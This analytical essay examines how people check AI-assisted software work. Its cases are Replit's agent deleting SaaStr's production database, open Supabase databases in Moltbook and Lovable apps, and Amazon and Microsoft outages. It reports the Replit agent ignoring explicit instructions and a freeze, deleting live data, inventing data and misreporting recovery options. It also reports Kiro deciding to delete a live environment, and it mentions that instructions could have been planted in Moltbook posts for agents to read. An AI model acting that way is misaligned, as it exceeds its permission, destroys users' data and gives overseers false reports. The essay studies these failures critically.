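Lemkin should have reconsidered how much to check the agent's work when the first real record went into the database. He had another chance to do so on Day 4, when the agent overwrote the database without permission. By then he had direct evidence that a harmful error was likely, and the useful question was whether the agent should have write access to those records at all.

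Some Replit users had already set up a second database with an outside company. To use invented figures, suppose that doing this would have taken Lemkin $200 worth of time and that losing the database would have cost him $10,000. If the second database removed nearly all of the danger, it was worth setting up once the chance of a deletion exceeded about 2%. The real loss would have depended on whether SaaStr had the same contacts elsewhere. But an agent that has just overwritten a database without being asked is surely more than 2% likely to do it again.

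### One database for tests and live use

Lemkin did not ask that question partly because he did not know that preview and development shared a database. According to SaaStr's account, "We never thought preview and dev databases would be … the same single database". heise online confirms that Replit used one database for previewing, testing and production. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, described the result in his reply on X: "@Replit agent in development deleted data from the production database."

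Professional teams normally keep live data in a separate database and experiment on a copy or on made-up records. This limits the damage an experiment can do. It also makes the move from trial to live use easier to notice, because somebody has to create the live database, move records into it and decide which people and programs get the password. Any of these steps can prompt the team to ask whether the code is ready.

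With a single database, promotion requires none of them. Users enter a real executive's details the same way they enter an invented one's. Clicking "Deploy" in Replit was a conspicuous step, which Lemkin had called a "pure dopamine hit", but deploying an app left the agent connected to the same data. Lemkin gave the agent a test database that became the real one, without anyone at SaaStr or Replit deciding that an experimental agent should control the company's contacts.

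In Lemkin's project only the contents of the database changed, so there was no decision for anyone to remember and reconsider, unlike in the earlier example, where a colleague set a script to run every night.

Some novices did sense the danger. In *How Do Deployments Affect Production Postgres Data?*, a thread on Replit's user forum, someone new to coding asks how to update a live app without overwriting its data. The reply recommends separate databases in principle but explains that Replit did not directly allow them. So even a user who noticed that a trial project had become a live one had to work around the product to protect the data. *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*, a post by Thom on Replit's blog, explains that the original design was attractive because sharing one database made changes simpler.

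### Defaults in place of judgement

Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced several changes on 20 July. The most important was automatic separation of development and production data, which Replit released in beta that month. Replit's *Development and production* now states that publishing an app creates a production database if the development database contains data. Replit's *Database upgrade* states that the agent cannot modify the production database. Because publishing the app triggers this protection, users no longer have to notice that their records have become valuable or hope that the agent will respect a freeze.

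This default would have prevented the deletion only if Lemkin's real records had been in a published app, because it depends on whether the app is published, not on how valuable the data is. The agent can still change real contacts loaded into an unpublished prototype. Publishing also copies changes in the database's structure from development to production, including deleted columns and tables, so a user who publishes without checking those changes could still lose live data to an agent's mistake. SaaStr expected existing apps to get the separation automatically, but owners of some older databases have to switch it on in the publishing settings and must therefore still judge whether their data needs it.

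Replit also improved its restore function, which saves the state of the database along with the code, so users don't have to decide when a project has become important enough to back up. Much of this existed already, since Lemkin's rollback worked, but the agent had given wrong information about it. Masad said the agent had lacked access to Replit's internal documentation, and the company provided it. That should make the agent's answers about recovery more accurate, though a user who has lost data would still be wise to try the restore button before believing that it cannot work.

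A third change was a planning mode, in which users can discuss a project while the platform prevents the agent from altering it. Lemkin had tried to get the same result by typing instructions in capital letters. The mode is a stronger tool, but users have to choose it, so it helps only those who already see the risk. According to SaaStr's account, the mode still would not enforce a true freeze.

### User, product or model

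The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* makes the case for user error. Replit's quick-start guide said that a rollback would reverse database changes, and Lemkin had apparently not read it. He never published his full prompts, so outsiders cannot judge how clear his instructions were. The Stack also doubts that a "swiftly created pet project" should be called production.

Lemkin briefly thought the data was gone because he had missed the guide, but that doesn't explain why it disappeared. His more serious mistake was to continue for days with the same setup after the agent had overwritten the database. Even if the app had too few users to be called "production", its records were real, and an error could destroy them just as thoroughly.

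Replit had also encouraged its customers not to think about how their databases were set up. When a Semafor interviewer asked Masad in January 2025 whether users needed to know how to set up a database, he replied, "It does it all for you" (*Replit CEO Amjad Masad on how computers as we know it will*). The company's website called Replit "the safest place for vibe coding". Customers who rely on these assurances leave Replit to decide where to keep live data, and will find it hard to notice when nobody has made that decision.

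The model also failed over several days by breaking explicit instructions, inventing data and misreporting what it had done. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that this was a problem with all companies' generative AI products, not Replit's in particular.

If the same unreliable agent had been working on a separate test database, it would have wiped some test records, and few people would have heard about it. A more obedient agent on the shared database would not have made this deletion, but a later mistaken command could still have deleted Lemkin's contacts. A better-informed user would have recovered faster and might have insisted on a second database after Day 4. Model failure therefore explains why the error happened, and product design explains most of why it affected real records. Masad's own statement that it "should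 never be possible" also places the responsibility on product design.

The incident cannot show how often this happens. It became famous because Lemkin had a large audience and the agent's apologies were quotable, and nobody has counted the projects in which test and live data shared a database without trouble. But Replit's design put real records at risk in every app that kept them in the shared database, whatever the user's habits, so the case is better evidence about the platform than about how people behave.

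A few days after the Replit incident, a product manager lost data to Google's Gemini command-line tool, according to ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse into why developers*. In 2026 a founder posting as lifeof_jer reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a coding agent had deleted a company's production database and its backups in nine seconds. A rollback like Lemkin's protects data only if the agent cannot also delete the saved copies.

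### Lemkin's later apps

Lemkin kept using Replit. He later wrote on SaaStr that he could not finish his first project, partly because he had chosen such a complex product. If that project was the app in this incident, it came to hold real data without reaching the stage at which most people would have thought to review it.

SaaStr's *The Day AI Agents Stopped Being Tools and Became My Team* reports that Lemkin had more than ten apps in production after 125 days of vibe coding. One of them had attracted over 500,000 users in 45 days. He was relying on AI far more than before, and with more at stake. Some of that added reliance is reasonable, because separate databases limit what an agent's error can destroy, and Lemkin had learned to question the agent's reports. But the evidence he offers is how much people use the apps, and use doesn't show that their data is safe, since the database the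 agent deleted in July 2025 was in use until that night.

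## Applications built by non-programmers and opened to others

The records that Replit's agent deleted belonged to Lemkin's own company. When a non-programmer builds an app and opens it to the public, most of the potential loss falls on the users, who seldom know how the maker built it. The maker may be unable to read the code and so cannot check it, however clear the stakes are, whereas a developer who skips a check can choose to do it next time.

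### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post, comment and vote, became famous within days in January 2026. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, wrote on X, "I didn't write a single line of code for @moltbook". He said he had a vision for the technical architecture and AI made it a reality. At the end of the month, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz browsed the site as ordinary visitors and within minutes found a way into its entire database.

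Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that anyone could read roughly 4.75 million records. They included 35,000 email addresses, 4,060 private conversations between agents, and 1.5 million tokens, the secret codes that programs use in place of passwords. With a token, a stranger could take over an agent's account. Some conversations contained keys to OpenAI accounts, which a thief could have used at the owner's expense. The 1.5 million agents belonged to only about 17,000 people, so the number of tokens overstates how many people were at risk. Strangers could also change the records, as Wiz showed by editing a live post. An attacker could have planted instructions this way for thousands of agents to read.

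Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, a service that lets a web page communicate directly with a database. Every visitor's browser receives a key with the page. Supabase intends this key to be public, because it only identifies the database. A set of rules in the database, called *row-level security*, controls who may read or change each row. For example, a rule might let users read a message only if they sent or received it. Moltbook's database lacked these rules, so anyone with the public key could read or change all of its data.

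A maker cannot find this fault by clicking around the app, because the page requests only the logged-in user's messages and displays the right ones whether or not the rule exists. Somebody has to bypass the page and send the database a different request. Lemkin spent most of his time on quality control, but his kind of testing would not have found the fault.

Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on 31 January, and Moltbook closed the last gap at 01:00, just under three hours later. The repair took four rounds. After Moltbook blocked access to the tokens and private messages, Wiz found that strangers could still edit every post. Once Moltbook stopped that, Wiz found another open table, which held 29,631 email addresses of people who had signed up for a forthcoming product. Moltbook could repair a fault soon after hearing about it but relied on Wiz to check whether any remained.

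It is unclear whether Schlicht could have found the problem himself. He said he had written no code, but he may be able to read it and simply not have looked. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same fault independently, which suggests it was easy to find for anyone who knew where to look.

### Missing access rules in apps made with Lovable

Lovable, a Swedish company, sells a tool that builds web apps from a description, and many of these apps store their data with Supabase. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) describes a March 2025 scan of 1,645 projects in a showcase of Lovable apps. A script opened each project's home page, recorded its requests for data and altered them to request all the data. The scan found inadequate access rules in 170 projects, or 10.3%. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and keys to paid services.

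Palmer worked for Replit, a Lovable competitor, but described the method in enough detail for others to repeat it. The script visited only home pages and never logged in, so it probably missed many gaps. The share of all Lovable apps with gaps could still be higher or lower, because people choose which apps to showcase.

In April 2025 Lovable added a security scan. According to Palmer, the scan checked only whether a table had any access rule, so a rule that let everybody read everything would have passed. A maker who cannot understand the rule has no reason to question the result, and may put real data into the app because the scan found no problem.

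The problem affected professionals as well as amateurs. Palmer first noticed it on Linkable, a site for turning LinkedIn profiles into web pages, which a Lovable employee maintained. Two months after the first warning, Palmer could still mark an order as paid without paying, by adding a record to Linkable's database.

The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-48757. *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), an entry by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10 and notes that Lovable disputes it, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own app's data. Accepting responsibility may give customers a stronger reason to check, much like the accountability that the architects in the focus group wanted, but it does not help customers who have never heard of access rules notice that one is missing.

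### Larger scans in 2026

The German security company Crissy Field, working with the newspaper Handelsblatt, published a much larger scan of Lovable apps in November 2026. KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) explains the method. The researchers found 159,041 Lovable projects in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and examined the 34,545 that used Supabase. Of these, 24,664 sent database records to visitors who had not logged in. Some records are meant to be public, such as a shop's products, but in 7,403 projects the records contained email addresses. One forum exposed more than 80,000 profiles and 200,000 chat messages. The researchers also found a set of more than 1,000 records with passport numbers.

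Crissy Field warns that some of the email addresses were public contacts or test data, and that the archive is not a representative sample of Lovable apps. It also sells security checks, so it has a commercial interest in reporting problems. The examples of passport numbers and private messages are therefore stronger evidence of a problem than the total.

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, examined fewer apps in more depth. They searched GitHub, a website where programmers store code, for projects made with Claude Code or Lovable in which AI had written at least 90% of the code. They found 984 live web apps and randomly chose 200. AI auditors searched the code for weaknesses, another AI agent tested whether an attacker could exploit them, and two researchers reviewed the remaining findings. They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities, about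 six per app, and 91% of the apps had at least one. About two thirds of the vulnerabilities were of high or critical severity. Because the sample includes Claude Code users, many of the makers may have been programmers, so the result is better evidence about AI-built apps than about apps built by amateurs.

Three other companies counted different things. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports a search by Red Access for material that people built with AI and hosting tools and left public. Symbiotic Security's *We scanned 1,072 vibe coded apps* covers flaws of every severity. Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps* reports a scan by UpGuard of websites that use Supabase, whether or not AI built them. UpGuard used each site's public key to request a table named "users".

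| Scan | What it covered | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palmer, March 2025 | 1,645 showcase projects | Inadequate access rules | 10% |
| Red Access, May 2026 | 380,000 public items | Sensitive company data | 1% |
| Deng and colleagues, June 2026 | 200 live apps | At least one vulnerability | 91% |
| Symbiotic Security, June 2026 | 1,072 sites | Any flaw | 98% |
| The same | The same | A critical flaw | 16% |
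| UpGuard, September 2026 | About 300,000 sites using Supabase | Tables anyone could read | 5% |
| Crissy Field, November 2026 | 34,545 Lovable projects using Supabase | Readable email addresses | 21% |

The shares run from 1% to 98% because the scans used different definitions of a problem. In the last two rows, UpGuard requested a single table and would have missed an open one called "customers", whereas Crissy Field looked at whatever the pages loaded. UpGuard's sites also include AI-built ones. These rows therefore don't show that AI-built apps are four times as likely to leak as others. A fair comparison would apply one test to AI-built and hand-written apps of the same kind.

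Even counts of critical flaws may be unreliable. Symbiotic Security reports 172 sites where strangers could delete records, but only 39 with tables that strangers could read in full. A Supabase database with sound access rules can accept a deletion request, delete nothing and return no error. A scanner that treated the missing error as proof of deletion would wrongly count that site as open, and checking the result would risk deleting other people's records.

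None of these scans measures harm. They count an open table of invented customers in an abandoned demo the same as an open table of patients. Deng and colleagues found a healthcare provider's platform that exposed a large amount of customer information, but exposure does not show that anyone stole the data. KIberblick relays Handelsblatt's statement that thieves could have exploited the gaps for at least a year, which also does not show that any did.

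A scan also cannot show that an app began as throwaway work. It records the app on one day, without showing what the maker first intended or how many people have since come to rely on it. Some of the 7,403 projects may be prototypes that were later put to serious use, and others may be products that their makers always meant to sell. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask a sample of owners why they built the app and when it first held a real user's data.

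### A basketball club's app

*Artifical Debt* (Brent, 2026) describes one small case that includes the history of an app. A cousin who had built a web app for a local basketball club a year earlier phoned Brent, a programmer, one evening. The app had stopped working two days before an important game, and the club apparently could not play without it. Brent was absorbed in a crime series at the time and admits to being unsure of the details.

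The cousin had vibe coded the app, did not know how to fix it, and had tried prompts that did not work. Brent would not debug an unfamiliar program in two days and could only suggest trying another agent. The post does not say what happened to the game.

The fault was obvious because the app had stopped working. The cousin knew the stakes and the deadline and was willing to put in the effort, but could not fix it. A careful reading of the code a year earlier might not have helped, since apps can fail when a service they depend on changes. A paper scoresheet or a copy of the fixture list could have reduced the damage, and preparing one takes no programming. But somebody at the club would have had to notice that the app had become essential, and people rarely think about this while an app works.

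### The spreadsheet that lost Covid cases

People came to depend on makeshift tools long before AI wrote software. In autumn 2020 Public Health England, then the national public health agency, received Covid test results from commercial laboratories as text files, and an automatic process copied them into Excel templates in an old file format that holds only 65,536 rows. Each case took up several rows, so a template was full after about 1,400 cases and the rest were left out. Between 25 September and 2 October, 15,841 positive cases were missing from the daily figures. Those people had received their results, but contact tracers got their details late.

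The economists Thiemo Fetzer and Thomas Graeber later found that areas of England where more cases had gone missing went on to have more infections and deaths. No scan of AI-built apps includes a comparable estimate of harm.

The row limit was public knowledge, and Public Health England could have found the loss without anybody reading code, by comparing the number of cases in the text files with the number in the templates. The agency failed to make this simple check on a process that had become vital. A better sense of the stakes could have prompted it to do so. The maker of the basketball club's app, by contrast, understood the stakes by the time of the phone call but could not act on that understanding.

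Offices have long relied on spreadsheets and small databases that an employee made for convenience, and managers often found out how much depended on one when it broke or its maker left. AI lets people make far more of these tools. According to Deng and colleagues, Lovable reported more than 100,000 new apps a day in early 2026. About 11% of the web apps the researchers collected from GitHub were live on the internet. Those apps may not resemble what Lovable's typical customer makes, but even if only 1% of Lovable's new apps went live, that would be more than 1,000 a day.

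The tools also look more finished than spreadsheets do. A new employee can see that a department runs on a spreadsheet and may well ask whether it is the right tool. An AI-built app can have a logo, a login page and a payment form on its first afternoon. Users tend to take a login page as a sign that their data is private, although it may control only what the page displays, not who can reach the data. Even experts can miss security flaws. Karpathy publicly marvelled at Moltbook in the same week that Wiz found its database open.

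People who build spreadsheets usually write the formulas themselves and can explain most of them, though the formulas may still be wrong. The maker of an AI-built app may never have seen its code, or may be unable to follow it. The app may also reach strangers sooner. Spreadsheets mostly stay on an office's own computers, but researchers told Axios that some AI tools made apps public unless the user changed a setting. An employee who meant to make a tool for six colleagues may not realize that anyone can find and open it through a search engine.

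### When the maker cannot check

The checking rule, p × d × L > c, shows why tiering checks by stakes fails here. Suppose a club secretary builds a membership app that has a 10% chance of a missing access rule (p), and a leak would cost the members $20,000 (L). The secretary cannot follow the code, so reading it has perhaps a 1% chance of catching the fault (d). Reading the code would therefore prevent an average loss of $20 but take $30 worth of time (c). Under the rule, the code should go unread, even though the expected loss is $2,000.

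If the stakes rise to $200,000, reading the code prevents an average of $200 in losses and becomes worth doing. The secretary who now reads it matches the amount of checking to the stakes, exactly as the architects recommend, but $19,800 of the $20,000 expected loss remains. A researcher who recorded only how much people check would conclude that the secretary was carefully adjusting to the stakes.

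A programmer who would catch 80% of such faults for $1,000 is a better choice. In the $20,000 app, this review would save the members $1,600 on average. But if the secretary would personally lose only $500 in a leak, the review would save the secretary just $40, so a maker who could obtain a good check may still decline to pay for it. Unwillingness needs a different remedy from inability, such as having the club pay or making the review a condition of collecting members' data. A stronger incentive would not help a maker who has neither the skill nor the money.

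People without programming skills can still lower the chance of a fault in the apps they build. *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (Andročec, 2026) reports an experiment in which a coding agent built six web apps twice, with prompts identical except for an added section of security requirements. The added section reduced the number of confirmed problems from 51 to 24, and none of the remaining problems was of high or critical severity. All six apps improved, which would happen by chance about once in 64 experiments if the added section made no difference. Deng and colleagues found that prompts asking for production-ready software were among the most effective measures, though they did not remove the risk.

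Non-programmers have to know enough to ask for security, and even then they cannot tell whether the request worked. In Andročec's experiment, the automated tools missed the most severe problem, which was found only through manual testing. A non-programmer who ran those tools would not have seen it in the report.

AI auditors may eventually give such makers a real way to check their apps. In the study by Deng and colleagues, four AI audits of an app took about 39 minutes on average and produced about 11 distinct warnings, of which about six were real. Unlike a programmer, a non-programmer can't sort the real warnings from the false ones, but could ask an agent to deal with all 11. Unnecessary changes might break something, though a broken page is easier to notice than a missing access rule. An app that passes such an audit is safer, but may still have flaws that the auditors missed.

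Makers can also apply tiering by limiting what an app is for. A maker who cannot verify access rules can decide not to collect passport numbers, or can use an established company's service for payments. Willison offered beginners this test when he asked whether a program involves passwords or private data, which they can answer without reading code. But the maker has to keep to the limit after the app becomes popular, and adding a date-of-birth field to a form can break it.

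Platforms can take some of these decisions away from makers, as Replit did when it separated test data from live data. Lovable now runs a quick security scan whenever a user publishes an app, but users have to start its more thorough scan themselves. The company says that neither scan guarantees security. Crissy Field recommends a review before customer data goes into an app and again after major changes. That timing would be better than checking at publication, since an app may be online for months before it holds data worth stealing.

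Supabase has gone further by changing its defaults. According to Abbi Labs, new tables have been closed to requests from web pages since 30 October 2026 unless somebody opens them. A forgotten setting is now more likely to break an app, which its maker will notice, than to leak its data. An agent asked to make the app work could still restore access too broadly. The change also doesn't affect existing tables, so the apps people have had longest to depend on keep their old access until somebody changes it.

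## Amazon, 2025 and 2026: disputed outages and a formal review rule

Unlike the makers of the membership app and the basketball app, Amazon's engineers can check their code, and they know that failures in the systems they run are expensive. AI tools still played some part in several disruptions at the company between December 2025 and March 2026, though the Financial Times (FT) and Amazon disagree about how large a part.

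### Kiro and the deleted environment

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer failed for 13 hours in one of the two mainland China regions of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division. Customers use the service to track their AWS spending. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the FT's account, which came from four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make some changes, and Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

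According to the FT, AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers operating them and gave the tools the same permissions. AWS would normally have required a second person to approve the change, but in this case it did not. Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. But a senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", which suggests they had switched the requests off or were approving them without much thought.

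In a reply published on 20 February 2026, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand. That is true, but as in the Replit incident, the permissions explain only why the deletion was possible. By the FT's account, Kiro chose to delete a live environment.

The two accounts also differ in emphasis. Amazon's post places the failure in one of 39 regions worldwide, but it was one of only two for customers in mainland China. Still, the stakes were probably lower than the headlines implied, because Amazon received no customer inquiries about the failure, and losing a spending report for half a day is more a nuisance than a disaster.

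AWS afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to production. A second reviewer is a sensible remedy for user error too, although The Decoder considers the rule somewhat at odds with the claim that user error was to blame. The rule shows that AWS had previously let one engineer, or one engineer's agent, change a live system alone.

The FT reported a second incident, involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that this incident affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon. Both sides therefore accept that the incident happened, but neither has published enough to show what anyone checked.

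### Four retail incidents in a week

Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents within a week in early March 2026, according to FT coverage cited in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). NDTV summarises internal documents, obtained by Business Insider, that give details of two of the incidents.

On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout. The fault caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and the documents name Q as one of the triggers. For six hours on 5 March, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts, and Amazon lost 6.3 million orders. Somebody had deployed a change to production without the formal documentation and approval process.

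In a second reply, published on 11 March, Amazon says that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In the incident that did involve AI, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". If both this reply and the internal documents are right, the advice led to the fault on 2 March, and AI played no part in the outage on 5 March, when Amazon lost more than 50 times as many orders. Roytburg's headline nevertheless attributes the website's crash to the AI's advice.

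This reading depends on Amazon's own account, and Amazon sells AI coding tools. A document prepared for a meeting on 10 March also provides some evidence of a wider problem. It originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that CNBC and the FT saw this wording, and that somebody deleted it before the meeting.

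The deletion may have corrected an unsupported claim or removed an embarrassing one. But the original wording and Amazon's reply could both be true, because the document described a trend over several months and the reply concerns outages from a single week.

### Following advice without using AI code

Most of the checks described so far apply to something the AI made or did, such as a script, a diagnosis or a command. According to Amazon, the engineer in the wiki incident made the change, and the AI only gave the engineer a mistaken belief about how the system worked.

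Amazon has not published the advice, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an old wiki page lists a setting as unused, but another team has since started using it to calculate delivery times. An engineer asks an AI tool whether the setting is safe to remove, and the tool answers yes. The engineer removes it correctly, and a reviewer finds no mistake in the change because the mistake is in the reason for making it. The tests also pass, unless one covers delivery times.

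To catch this kind of error, somebody has to ask where the advice came from. The engineer could check the wiki page's date or ask the team that owns the system, either of which might take five minutes. A person who reads an old page directly sees its date and perhaps the name of someone they know left the company years ago. An AI's answer may leave these out, so it can look as current as one based on yesterday's documentation.

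The engineer might have made the same mistake reading the page without AI, so the incident doesn't show that the tool made an error more likely. Still, Amazon's further statement that the cause was "unrelated to AI" is hard to accept. Amazon means that its systems let one engineer's error spread too far, which explains the size of the damage but not the error itself. The engineer made the error by relying too much on the tool's bad advice, and that is true regardless of who typed the code.

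A company that tracks only AI-written code would record no reliance on AI here. The surveys on how often developers check AI-generated code would also miss it, because a developer could truthfully answer "always" and still act on an AI's unchecked claim about a live system.

### A disputed rule and a documented one

Press reports describe two new rules at Amazon that are easy to confuse. The FT reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the retail site's technology, planned to have senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. Rogelberg (2026), in *Proceed with caution*, reports that Amazon denies requiring this. In its own post, Amazon goes further, saying it is "false" that it introduced any new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

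The other rule is a 90-day "code safety reset", which covers about 335 "Tier-1" systems that directly affect customers. Engineers changing these systems must record the change in an approval tool, pass automated checks based on the company's reliability rules, and get two people to review their work. Treadwell said the aim was to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the shopping site.

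Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* describes the reset as applying to critical systems, with no exemption for human-written code. The reset is therefore compatible with Amazon's denial, since Amazon could tighten review on its most important systems without adding any rule about AI. Tighter review of critical systems is also closer to the rule that the architects in the focus group described.

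The rules would have covered different incidents.

| Rule | Kiro, December | AI advice, March | Unapproved change, 5 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes by less senior engineers | Only if the engineer was less senior | Only if the engineer was less senior and advice counts as assistance | No, if no AI was involved |
| Two reviewers for Tier-1 retail systems | No, since this was an AWS service | Yes, if the system was on the list | Yes, if the system was on the list |
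| Peer review for all production access | Yes | Yes, if retail had the same rule | Yes, if retail had the same rule |

The review rule would not necessarily have prevented the incidents it covers. Two reviewers could have approved the change based on the wiki page, especially if they had learned about the system from the same page. The change on 5 March bypassed an existing approval process, so a second process would help only if the software blocked changes that had not gone through it.

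### Who decides which changes are critical

When tiering is informal, the engineer making a change estimates how much damage it could do. Under the reset, somebody has already made that judgment for each system. The engineer can therefore know how closely to check a proposal without fully understanding it, and cannot choose a lower tier because they are busy.

The list can still be wrong. An ordinary system may supply data to a Tier-1 system, so a fault in the ordinary system can stop customers from paying. A minor tool left off the list may later become essential, which is the drift through promotion described earlier. A list of software systems may also leave out wiki pages, yet an incorrect wiki page contributed to an outage.

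A rule based on AI use would be harder to apply. If an engineer asks an AI a question and then writes the code by hand, the record of the change may not show that AI was involved. The engineer would have to declare it, knowing that doing so meant waiting for a senior colleague. As AI comes to assist with nearly every change, labeling changes as AI-assisted would also stop distinguishing risky ones from routine ones.

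Formal review takes a lot of time. If engineers make 20 changes a week to each of the 335 systems and one person already reviews each change, adding a second half-hour review would take 3,350 hours a week, the full working time of about 84 people.

The value of a second review depends on how many errors the second reviewer finds that the first missed. If each reviewer independently catches 60% of harmful errors, the second catches another 24% of them (0.4 × 0.6). If there is a 1% chance of a harmful error and the extra half hour costs $50, the second review is worthwhile when an unnoticed error would cost more than about $21,000. The fault on 2 March would be well above that threshold even if Amazon lost only $1 on each of the 120,000 orders, or $120,000 in total. The rule applies equally to a spelling correction on the same system, which would fall below the threshold.

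Real reviewers are also not independent. Each may look less carefully because the other is there, and both tend to miss the same difficult errors. Long queues can make review less effective if engineers combine small changes into one large one to save waiting time, because large changes are harder to review. If engineers describe urgent changes as emergencies to avoid the queue, the riskiest changes may get the least review.

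Civil aviation has had a published rule of this kind for decades. DO-178C, a standard from the US aviation body RTCA, sorts aircraft software into five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Level A software must meet 71 objectives, and someone other than the developer must verify 30 of them. Level D software must meet 26 objectives, and level E none.

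The level comes from a safety assessment of the aircraft's systems, so programmers do not choose how closely others check their work. The standard also addresses one gap in a list like Amazon's. If a minor program could interfere with a critical one, developers must either isolate it or hold it to the higher level. An online shop changes its software too often to copy the whole procedure, but it could check whether any system that feeds data to checkout could interfere with it.

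Amazon's 90-day reset was also temporary, although checkout would be just as important after it ended. Treadwell promised "more durable solutions", including fixed automated rules and AI agents that check changes. Ending the extra review makes sense if these catch as much as the second reviewer did, but ending it merely because 90 days had passed without incident would be a scheduled form of drift through familiarity.

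### Outages that people wrongly blame on AI

By 2026, people had begun to suspect AI when a large service failed. An outage of Microsoft 365, which includes Outlook and Teams, affected many customers from 16:20 UTC on 12 November 2026 until 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026). While the cause was still unclear, an IBTimes UK headline (*Angry Netizen Blames Microsoft Outage*, 2026) featured someone who blamed Microsoft's faith that AI could do better than humans.

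Microsoft had already denied this. In a statement of 13 November, quoted in Windows Central's *"We are deeply sorry" Microsoft apologizes for major outage*, it said the problem was "not related to cyber or AI / agents" and blamed an earlier upgrade to network capacity. In its preliminary report two days later, Microsoft instead blamed a defect in an update from July.

*Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the defect affected gateway servers, which pass traffic to services such as Exchange email. Under heavy load, processes on a server competed for the same locked resource until the server ran out of processing power and memory. On 12 November, traffic from Teams had moved to these servers while nearly 14% of their capacity was out of service. When one server stopped responding, its traffic moved to the next, which then failed in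 the same way. At the worst point, within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

The stakes called for serious checks, and Microsoft made them, but under conditions in which the fault was unlikely to appear. The update passed load tests that focused on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, while the defect was worse on machines with more cores. The update also ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble, but this was weak evidence of safety because this combination of load and lost capacity had not yet occurred.

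Microsoft's final *Post Incident Report* (2026) still names the hidden defect as the cause but revises some details. For example, it attributes the missing capacity to planned maintenance, not to an unrelated issue from the day before, as the preliminary report did. Microsoft therefore ruled out AI before it had correctly identified why capacity was missing. It may have had good grounds, such as records showing that no agent had acted on the network. But the mechanism alone was not enough to rule out AI, because a person and an AI can write the same faulty code.

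AWS had a larger failure on 19 and 20 October 2025, when DynamoDB, a database service that many other services depend on, became unreachable in its Northern Virginia region. In its report, AWS traced the failure to conventional automation that updates the service's internet addresses. One copy of the program was running late and replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old set as out of date, which left DynamoDB with no address.

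The result resembles the Kiro incident, although no AI agent decided to delete anything. In both cases, software with wide permissions removed something that a live service needed. If a company responded to such failures by restricting only AI agents, its ordinary automation would be just as able to cause them.

### Why incident reports cannot give a failure rate

Microsoft's incident report is useful because it shows which checks existed, which ones people skipped and why the others missed the fault. Anyone who tests software on old machines can learn from it, whether or not they use AI.

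Reports cannot show how often checking fails, because they leave out the errors that checks caught. Suppose reviewers at one company stop 99 harmful changes and miss one, while reviewers at another see only one harmful change and miss it. The public hears of one outage at each company, even though d is 99% at the first and zero at the second.

The number of changes is missing too. Amazon told the FT it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To test this, it would have to compare incident rates for changes made with and without AI. Suppose AI is involved in 40 of 100 incidents. If AI assisted with 80% of all changes, each AI-assisted change would be only a sixth as likely to cause an incident as a change made without AI. If it assisted with only 10%, each would be six times as likely to cause one. Survey claims about AI-linked outages also omit the number of changes.

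Even a cluster of incidents can arise by chance. If Amazon's shopping site averaged one high-severity incident a week, and the incidents were unrelated, as Amazon says they were, the site would have four or more in a week about once a year. The trend in the internal document would be better evidence of a change if Amazon published the monthly figures behind it.

Publicity also affects which incidents people hear about. The Cost Explorer failure became news because Kiro was involved and employees talked to a newspaper, while a similar failure with an ordinary script might have stayed in an internal report. This makes AI look more dangerous than it is. But companies that sell AI tools have reason to define AI involvement narrowly, and bad advice from AI is easy to leave out of a report because it may leave no trace in the code.

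Amazon's approval tool could supply much of the missing information. Engineers already have to use it to document each critical change. If they also recorded what the AI wrote or advised, and reviewers recorded the faults they found, Amazon could compare the errors reviewers caught with those that later reached customers. It could then calculate d separately for AI-assisted changes and for other changes, and see whether the second reviewer was finding anything.
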